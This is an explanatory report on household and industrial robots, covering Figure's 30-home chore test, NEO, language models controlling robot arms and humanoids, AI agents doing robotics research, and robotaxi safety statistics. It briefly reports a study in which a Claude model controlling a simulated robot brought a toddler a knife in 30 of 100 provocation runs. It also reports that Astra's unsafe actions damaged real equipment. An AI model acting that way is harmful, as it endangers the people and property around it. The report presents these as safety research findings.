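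The company's customers provide a more practical test. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets other companies fine-tune its models and run them over the internet. Its early partners' machines range from kitchen robots to a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah. The partners all follow much the same routine of collecting demonstrations, training the model, trying it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. One partner, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers, small parts used to build the robot itself.

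Four days is very quick for industrial automation, but GPT-3 could take on a new task as soon as someone typed a few examples. Lee considers RT-2 robotics' "GPT-3 moment", while The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* places robots one generation earlier. The customers' routine fits the GPT-2 comparison better. Before GPT-3, developers also had to fine-tune language models for each job, and a business that needs 99 percent reliability can't yet rely on a robot that gets new tasks right 60 to 80 percent of the time.

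## Robots in unfamiliar homes: Figure's 30-home test and the first products

A robot sold for homes has to work in rooms it has never seen. A business can spend four days teaching a robot to smooth one kind of part, but few families would record demonstrations in their bedroom to teach one to make the bed. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, tested its robots in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots controlled by its newest model, Helix 2.5. They completed 237 of 420 chores, or 56 percent.

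Figure's earlier demonstrations of housework were impressive. In *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute task, and in *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids reset a bedroom in under two minutes. But Figure had trained that earlier model on data from the places where the robots would work, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. For the new test, the company collected no data in the 30 homes.

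### Three chores and their results

The rules and results below come from Park (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's report. The last two columns compare Helix 2.5 with a version without pretraining on human behaviour.

| Chore | Success meant | Time limit | No pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
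| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9 percent for the version without pretraining, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3 percent.

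Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores, which made its test stricter than the one Physical Intelligence ran in unseen homes in 2025, when π0.5 earned partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put the towels down in any position and messed up the bedding.

All-or-nothing scoring understates how well the robots tidy. If each of the 14 toys carries the same independent risk of failure, a 40 percent chance of collecting them all implies a success rate of 0.40^(1/14), or about 94 percent, per toy. The same calculation gives about 89 percent per towel, so the robots were probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, although the success rates for the whole tasks suggest the opposite. Most parents would also be pleased with 13 of 14 toys in the basket, but to clear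 the whole room nine times out of ten, a robot would need a success rate of more than 99 percent per toy.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted about four hours of video from the homes. In one scene, a robot failed to grasp the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The robot tidied the room in about a minute and a half. Folding four towels took more than five minutes.

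Nobody outside Figure has tested its home demonstrations, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). In November Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. Adcock answered with a 41-second clip of a robot finding an apple again after someone moved the table it was on, which proves very little. The 420 scored trials are much better evidence, because Figure published its failures and its rules, and because a company that wanted to exaggerate would hardly have claimed only 56 percent.

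### What "zero-shot" covered

Figure describes the result as zero-shot, meaning that the robots attempted the chores without training on the homes, toys, towels and bedding in the test. But they had been trained on the chores themselves. Starting from one pretrained model, Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore on data from other places, then used that policy unchanged in all 30 homes. The test therefore shows how well a robot that has learned to fold towels can fold unfamiliar ones, but not whether it could work out how to do a new chore, such as ironing a shirt.

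To make sure the objects were new, Figure had an AI model compare them with the training data for each chore, and people then reviewed the results. The pretraining data was much broader. 腾讯科技 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of it, but the collection is so large that 1.9 percent could still be about 300,000 videos. Folding towels and making beds are among the most common household jobs, and a robot would have far fewer recordings to learn from for a rarer job, such as descaling a kettle.

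The homes may also have been easier than average. All 30 were rentals in one region, and a rented home is probably less cluttered than one where a family has lived for ten years.

### Paying people to film their housework

The pretraining data comes from Index, an app through which Figure pays people to film chores and other work from their own viewpoint. People can also use the app to hire someone who films while doing their housework. Figure first tried to buy such data, but found that suppliers couldn't provide enough variety, volume or quality. By late August 2026, Index had more than 16 million videos from 108 countries and regions, and Figure had paid out $15 million, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026). That works out at a little under a dollar a video.

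In September people were uploading about 35 minutes of recordings to Index every second, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026). Since 35 minutes is 2,100 seconds, Index was growing by 2,100 years of recordings a year. At that rate Figure would collect Ken Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about 48 years, compared with 1,700 years at the pace Generalist reported in November 2025. It would take longer if many of the uploads are unusable, and less time if the app keeps growing. Index had 44,000 weekly users in late August and 115,000 less than four weeks later.

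Figure has found a way to buy training data on a scale closer to what language model developers got for free. Whether the data is worth the money depends on how well a robot can learn from watching people. In an earlier experiment, Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate from human video alone.

The 30-home test is stronger evidence because Figure trained two sets of policies that differed only in whether they had been through Index first. Both used the same network design and data for each chore, and the evaluation was blind. The difference between 35 and 237 successes is far too large to be luck.

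However, the comparison exaggerates how much Figure's robots improved. Koetsier describes the rise from 9 to 56 percent as a jump in the robots' performance within a month, but the 9 percent score came from a policy that started from random numbers, not from an earlier product. Helix 02, the previous model, had started from a model of images and text, as most of its rivals do. Figure has shown that pretraining on its recordings works much better than no pretraining, but a fairer comparison would be with a policy that had first learned from web data.

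A second comparison comes closer to that. On the same task, Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often as Helix 02, even though it used half as much task data and, unlike Helix 02, had not trained in the place where it was working. This may be the more valuable result for a company that hopes to sell to households, because it means the company no longer has to teach the robot a chore again in every home.

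Figure also reports a scaling law. It trained four models of the same size on different amounts of data from Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting a robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. The company used the results from the models trained on less data to forecast the fourth's error almost exactly. But prediction error is a poor guide to whether a robot will complete a task, and Figure's chore results compare only models trained on all of Index with models trained on none of it.

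Other researchers' results suggest that adding data alone would improve reliability slowly. If failures fell at the median rate in Sartor and Thompson's review, Figure would need roughly 900 times as much data to cut its failure rate from 44 percent to 10 percent. This estimate is very rough, and better training methods could make progress faster, as they seem to have done for GEN-1.

### Four failures a day

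If the trials were independent, the usual 95 percent range for Helix 2.5's true success rate would be about 52 to 61 percent. They weren't fully independent, since one cramped bedroom could spoil several attempts. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials in each home and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. There were about 14 trials per home. If ρ were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance would be 2.3 times as large and the range would widen to about 49 to 64 percent.

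Even the top of that range would make a frustrating servant. Suppose a household gives its robot ten tasks a day.

| Success rate | Average failures | Days with no failure at all |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 4.4 a day | About 1 in 300 |
| 90% | 1 a day | About 1 in 3 |
| 99% | 1 in ten days | 9 in 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a hundred days | 99 in 100 |

Rivière and Denain of Epoch AI estimate that a robot with more than 90 percent reliability at laundry and cleaning would open a large market at about $20,000. A 90 percent reliable robot would still fail about once a day in this household, but people already put up with robot vacuums that get stuck under the sofa. What they would accept depends on the kind of failure, since a crooked towel takes a few seconds to fix but a wet duvet in the wrong cupboard could take an evening.

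At $20,000 over an assumed five-year life, the robot costs about $11 a day before electricity and repairs. If it attempts ten jobs a day, each completed job costs about $2 at 56 percent reliability and $1.20 at 90 percent. The 80-cent saving matters less than the owner's time. With the less reliable robot, the owner has to check all ten jobs and finish about four of them, and might find it quicker to do all ten.

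### NEO and the people who help it

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots offered to households. It is about 1.68 metres tall and has a soft body under a washable cover, according to the maker's figures in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). Cables move its fingers much as tendons move human ones, and its hands can sense touch and control their force. But *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) concludes that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

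1X charges $20,000 for early access or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The monthly payments would reach the purchase price after about 40 months. For $499, a household could instead buy about three visits from Gatsby's cleaning robots, at $150 each.

The company promises only "basic autonomy" at first. For an unfamiliar or complicated chore, the owner can book a remote expert to supervise the robot. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that operators would initially control the robot. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset.

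Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in October 2025. A person controlled everything she saw it do, and it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. NEO may have improved since then, but her test shows that a robot can be slow even when a person controls it.

It is hard to tell how many homes have a NEO. In early October 1X was still taking pre-orders and said US deliveries would start in 2026, with deliveries to subscribers later and to other countries from 2027. Salvador points out that these plans aren't evidence of widespread use. A long waiting list wouldn't be good evidence either, since a place on it costs only a refundable $200.

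One hour of remote help a day would also cost about $450 a month at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, which is nearly all of the $499 subscription. 1X could hire operators in countries with lower wages, or accept losses for a while because the operators' work produces training data. In the long run, the price makes sense only if NEO seldom needs help. If it needed help for a tenth of its working time, one operator could in theory look after ten robots, but the real number would be smaller because many households want their cleaning done at the same hours.

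Until then, such a robot mostly shifts domestic work to an operator somewhere else. A cleaner who lost a client this way would still be displaced, and that could happen well before robots can do housework alone.

### Strangers' eyes and heavy machines

A remote operator sees into the home through the robot's cameras. Salvador advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. An autonomous robot needs cameras too, but it could in principle process the images on board and delete them, whereas an operator needs a live picture. The connection is also a greater security risk than a home camera's, because a hacker who took over the robot could open a door as well as watch.

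Physical safety is harder to guarantee at home than in a factory. When BMW tried out a Figure humanoid at its South Carolina plant, it added safety barriers and partitions. A living room has no such barriers, and a toddler won't know how to stay safe around a robot.

Robert Gruendel, who used to run product safety at Figure, filed a lawsuit against the company in November 2025. He says he lost his job because he had told executives the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has yet tried the claims. Whatever the outcome, engineers have to balance usefulness against safety, because a robot strong enough to lift a laundry basket or a heavy pan is also strong enough to hurt someone.

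1X tries to reduce the danger by making NEO soft and light, at about 30 kg. But any two-legged robot can fall over, and cutting its power in an emergency may make it fall. If NEO's centre of mass is halfway up its body, a fall releases about as much energy as dropping a 10 kg sack from 2.5 metres. The soft cover would spread the blow, which might protect an adult but not a baby on the floor.

Figure's 56 percent result is a poor measure of these risks, because a toy left under the sofa and an emergency stop each count as one failure. For a product, the two need separate numbers. If one task in a thousand created a danger that a trained supervisor would have stopped, a household giving its robot ten tasks a day would face such a danger about every hundred days, and 10,000 such households would together face about a hundred a day.

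People who need care at home may benefit most from a capable robot, but they are also among the easiest to injure. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but raised concerns about safety and ease of use. The studies covered many kinds of care robot, so they can't show that a humanoid could safely help someone out of bed.

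### Whether homes will come early or late

In a podcast interview published in November 2026, Adcock said he hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he couldn't promise it. He has also described the company as "largely constrained by data and compute". On this view, homes are difficult because they vary, and enough recordings of people at home will overcome that difficulty.

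Starting in homes also makes commercial sense. Slowness matters less there than in a factory, and a small mistake doesn't stop a production line. The robot takes over chores that people dislike and do unpaid, so it doesn't have to be strictly cheaper than a hired worker.

One argument for leaving homes until later is that a household might have two hours of suitable work a day for the same $20,000 machine, while a factory could run it for sixteen. The purchase cost per working hour would then be eight times higher at home. Factories and warehouses can also have a technician nearby, whereas homes have the most varied conditions and the least supervision.

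Recent sales don't clearly support either side. HumanoidMegaHub, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026. These buyers may want a robot partly because visitors like to look at it, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether people will buy one to do housework.

On present evidence, the sceptics have the better argument about general-purpose robots, but the optimists may be right about machines with a short list of chores. A laundry robot such as Isaac stays in one place, so it can't fall on anyone, and it handles far fewer kinds of object. A humanoid meant to do any household chore has to solve every problem at once, including those that more video won't fix. In October Musk postponed customer deliveries of Tesla's Optimus humanoid until late 2027, blaming the hands and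 durability as well as the AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Adcock says that Figure will sell to consumers only after it has proved its robots safe and reliable, and it will probably lease them.

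## Language models that control robots or speed up robotics research

Figure, Generalist and Physical Intelligence improve their robots largely by collecting more recordings of physical work. General-purpose AI has advanced much faster without such recordings. If that progress carried over to robots, the shortage of robot data would matter much less.

Progress in language models could carry over to robotics in three ways. A language model could plan a job while a robot model handles the movements, or it could control the robot directly. AI agents could also do the work of robotics researchers, such as writing simulators and training code.

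### Planning the job and leaving the movements to a robot model

Language models were used to plan robots' actions before ChatGPT was released. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill required the robot to get a rag and go to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag. Separate software had to turn steps such as "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved harder than planning them.

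Companies still divide the work this way. According to Epoch AI, Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of planning, and Elon Musk has said that Grok, his company's language model, will coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots.

Better planning doesn't make a robot more dexterous. The blogger ameliakmichael points out that robot models use fairly small language models, with 3 billion parameters in π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. Once the model can reliably identify the objects on a table, further gains in language or vision do little to improve the robot's movements.

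Adding a planner can even worsen a robot model's performance. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, tested language models that could accept, change or replace the movements proposed by MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. But on three new tasks at which MolmoAct always failed, the language model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded a significant share of the time. Planners therefore seem to help most with unfamiliar tasks, where robot models are weakest.

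### Letting the language model move the robot

Until this autumn, language models could hardly control a robot without a robot model's help. The models that Berman and colleagues tested completed at most 5.5 percent of the kitchen tasks on their own, and none could make a simulated humanoid stand up. The simulator also paused while the model worked out each command. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, so they were 200 to 400 times too slow.

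OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Within days, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes, and its fifth attempt at painting the Golden Gate Bridge was strikingly good. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) then tested the model 50 times on each of 42 simulated tasks.

At every turn, the model receives the instruction, images from three cameras, the positions of the arms and a text record of what it has done so far. It replies with a target position, angle and opening width for one or both grippers. Conventional software calculates the joint movements and carries them out. The model then gets new images and a measure of how far the gripper ended up from the target, and chooses its next move, for up to 100 turns.

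新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a different simulated test, in which removing that measure of error cut success at following instructions from 90 to 80 percent and raised the average time from 33 to 58 minutes.

Astra completed 22.5 percent of Zhang and colleagues' trials, compared with 19.3 percent for the best of 40 publicly listed robot policies and less than 1 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. Astra and the robot policies were good at very different things.

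| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra had some help that the robot policies did not, a written description of each task and how it was scored. It also led on another simulated benchmark in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), with 57.1 percent success against 42.9 percent for the best robot model listed. Ten times the computing budget raised Astra's score to 69.2 percent.

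Tests on real robots also show rapid improvement. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 two-armed tasks, repeating each 30 times. Astra averaged 19.6 percent, and two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to spread out a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by earlier models.

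### A humanoid that can use an abacus but can't load a washing machine

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on whole-body control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

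GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. At the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts.

The models did worst at chores. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Clothes crumple and a plate has to fit between the prongs of a rack, whereas an abacus bead can only slide along its rod. Even so, five practice attempts are very little compared with the hour of robot data per task that GEN-1 needed.

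A simulation represents contact poorly and leaves out much else that makes physical work difficult. Its cameras never slip out of alignment, its motors don't wear, and dropping a plate does no real damage. When Zhang and colleagues moved to real hardware, some of the model's unsafe actions damaged equipment.

Language models can manage simpler tasks with a real robot arm. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on the company's physical test, and Sol, which costs a quarter as much per word processed, scored 78. But the best language model succeeds only one time in ten on the hardest tasks in another real-robot benchmark, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees.

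Nine out of ten attempts fail. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, or roughly $230 an hour, so direct control would cost far more than a worker even if it never failed. It needs much cheaper models as well as better ones. Sol's score on the physical arm suggests that prices could fall quickly, although Sol did much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra with the humanoid.

Playground, which ranks robot-control models, projects that the best model would complete nine in ten of those hardest tasks within a year if progress since September continued. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and two models released eight days apart account for nearly three-quarters of the gain on Playground's rating scale. But the improvement is broad. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the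 time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising only 8 percentage points in the year before.

General AI progress may not be the whole explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 perform much better at robot control than their coding scores would predict, and Playground suggests that their developers trained them specifically to control robots. If so, these models may depend on robot data after all, though Playground's results can't show whether they do.

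### AI agents as robotics researchers

An AI agent might help more by developing a robot's software than by controlling the robot. Normally, after each attempt at a task, researchers put the objects back, judge whether the attempt worked and change the code. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) handed most of this work to coding agents that ran real two-armed robots.

The agents first used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write a reward function that scores each attempt. They also wrote the routine that resets the scene, and people checked both. The agents then worked alone, reading research papers, editing the training code, running the robot and keeping the changes that raised its success rate.

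The robot succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks such as plugging pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, but it could retry up to eight times. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44 percent chance of success on each would complete the task 99 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.56^8 ≈ 0.99. The robot could also react to its last mistake, so its tries were not independent, and this calculation shows only how much retries can raise a success rate.

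The study also shows that simulation results can be misleading. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved the T-shaped block task in a simulator, but two failed on the real robot.

Adding robots sped up the work, but with diminishing returns. One robot took five hours to learn to push the block, while eight took about two hours, or about 16 robot-hours in total. With more robots, each one stood idle for longer because the agents spent more time reading one another's results. The cost of running the language models also grew faster than the number of robots.

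Other agents write programs for the robot instead of training a policy. 智东西 describes how RAX, a system from Harvard, Nvidia and other institutions, learned to use an air fryer by experimenting, without anyone teleoperating the robot. Its agent took 44 minutes and wrote 23 analysis scripts before the robot first grasped the handle. Once the agent found a sequence that worked, it saved the steps as a program the robot could run quickly.

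Agents can also build simulators. In *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, 张 (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley gave GPT-6 Astra a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge. In less than an hour, it built a simulation of the scene, including how the sponge deformed. It then wrote and tested a control program that worked on the real robot. In one trial, the robot misjudged the bar's weight and knocked it over, so the researchers gave the AI a video of the accident, and it corrected the simulation and the program. OpenAI's robot-hand team had no good model of soft fingertips in 2018. An agent that can build such models on request would remove a serious obstacle, but a test with one sponge is limited evidence that agents can do so.

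Ambi Robotics already uses this approach to update its parcel sorters, and about 30 percent of its US machines have the update. 张 says each updated robot sorts more than 15,000 extra parcels a year. If a machine sorted 300 parcels an hour for 4,000 hours a year, that would be an increase of only about 1 percent.

There is less evidence that AI can design better robot hardware. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, cites agents that develop designs and controllers together in simulation, but separates this from evidence about hardware that has been built. According to the review, a model that gets better at programming can help write the code that trains its successor, but a robot that gets better at grasping can't.

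### Could frontier models leapfrog robot models?

ameliakmichael argues that trends in robot data could lead forecasters to badly underestimate the pace. A sufficiently capable general model might build realistic simulators, recover hand movements from existing videos or invent a better way to train robots. A robotics laboratory could then make a sudden advance soon after such a model came out, without collecting much new data. The blogger also doubts parts of this argument, since robots may need data that only physical practice can supply, and coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics.

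GPT-6 Astra makes the idea more plausible. It succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a jump that the trends in robot data would not have predicted.

The main counter-argument is that language models already understand most tasks well enough but fail at the movements. In a small trial reported in *VICTR* (2026), Astra put a square on a peg 20 percent of the time and never completed a sorting task. *VICTR* describes it as a capable planner limited mainly by physical execution. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra lift to the wrong height or approach from the wrong angle when it seemed to have interpreted the task correctly. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model as a backup in case its internet connection failed.

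But many of these errors occur because the model misunderstands the physical scene. In the test that 新智元 describes, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor that identified the object at any point in the gripper's view and reported its distance. Mythos Preview's success rate then rose from 6 to 32 percent without any practice at moving.

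Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models almost always behaved safely when they answered written questions about household situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the results are evidence against the view that movement is the only problem left to solve.

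Better general models could correct mistakes in identifying and locating objects. They are less likely to provide information that cameras can't capture, such as whether a plug has clicked into place. Their slowness may be easier to overcome. RAX suggests having a large model work out the task slowly and produce a program that runs quickly. *VICTR* proposes training small models to imitate large ones.

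### What faster AI research would mean for physical work

A general model that could transform robotics may arrive soon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They estimate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

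They describe that last stage as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so it isn't a forecast about plumbers or warehouse workers. The 1.7 figure comes mainly from an outside estimate for one company, Anthropic, and concerns AI research. Robotics would gain less if much of its development time goes into physical work that AI can't speed up. If that share is p, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the overall speed-up is

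S = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

If p is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, making the rest of the work 1.7 times faster would speed up development by only 26 percent. Even if the rest took no time, development would only be twice as fast. If p were one fifth, it could be at most five times as fast. Better simulators would lower p by replacing some physical trials, so the Berkeley experiment is important even though it involved only one sponge.

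Physical trials can be fairly quick. XDOF can run 480 a day on six robot stations. By the rule of three, showing that a robot is 99.9 percent reliable requires about 3,000 successes in a row, or a little over six days of trials at that rate. More stations would shorten this, but each new task or type of home needs its own trials.

Durability testing is much harder to speed up. Testing a hundred robot hands for 100 hours each doesn't show what happens to a hand after 10,000 hours, and running one for that long takes about 14 months. Engineers can shorten these tests by using heavier loads, but only if they know what is likely to break. Durability was one of Musk's reasons for postponing Optimus. An AI system might redesign a finger joint overnight, but somebody would still have to make the part, fit it and test it until it wore out. The number of robots that factories can build also limits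 progress.

Updating the software on existing robots involves fewer of these delays. A company can send better control software to thousands of machines over the internet, as long as their motors, hands and sensors are good enough to use it. Sudden progress in AI would therefore probably improve warehouse arms and other robots already at work well before many homes had a humanoid.

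## Robotaxis: how long it took to get from demonstration to service

Driverless taxis have gone from demonstrations to a paid service with no staff on board, which no general-purpose robot has done. Their task was easier in some ways, because robots are better at finding their way around than at handling objects, and streets have lanes, signs and traffic laws, although pedestrians can still step into the road unexpectedly. Even so, Waymo took 11 years to open its first driverless service to the public and another six to reach about 4,000 cars.

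### From a desert race to 14 cities

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a desert course of similar length, and in November 2007 six completed a course through mock city traffic on a closed air base.

Google hired leading engineers from these races and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. By the autumn of 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel taking over. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel.

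The public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in Phoenix, though a commercial service had seemed close. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, dates the next launches to 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin.

Expansion has since sped up. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates for each city, listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. In October the fleet had roughly 4,000 cars, and Waymo reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the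 end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

Waymo provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, according to state records cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). With about 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, each car averaged roughly 24 rides a day. If all 4,000 of its cars were equally busy, Waymo would provide about 680,000 rides a week nationwide. The true number is probably lower, because its newest services are still opening gradually.

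### Forecasts that came too early

People who knew the technology well expected robotaxis much sooner.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will have access to self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service in one city in 2020 |
| 2016 | Lyft co-founder John Zimmer: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
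| 2016 | Ford: a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in 2025, with an employee in each car |

All these forecasters had something to sell, which may explain some of their optimism. But a forecast based on actual growth was also too early. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested they would probably reach a million by early 2026. Waymo was probably still well short of that in September.

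### Why the last stretch was so long

Most miles are easy to drive, so a car can perform well in a demonstration long before it is safe. Making it safe is hard because there are so many kinds of rare situation. For example, if there were 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation and a car met each one once every 100 million miles on average, it would meet one of them every 10,000 miles. Completely solving one kind would remove only a ten-thousandth of the danger.

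A single rare case can ruin a company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

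It is also hard to prove that a car seldom fails. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far cars would have to drive without a failure:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here R is the probability of driving one mile without the failure, C is the desired confidence level, and n is the number of miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, we set R to 0.99999999 and C to 0.95, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999999), or about 300 million miles. This is the rule of three, applied to miles instead of attempts.

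Test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 300 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no fatal crashes. One would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two would raise it to about 630 million. A crash would count even if it wasn't the self-driving car's fault, if the comparison includes every crash, as Waymo's does. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

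Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 300 million figure comes from an exact formula, so it doesn't have this problem.

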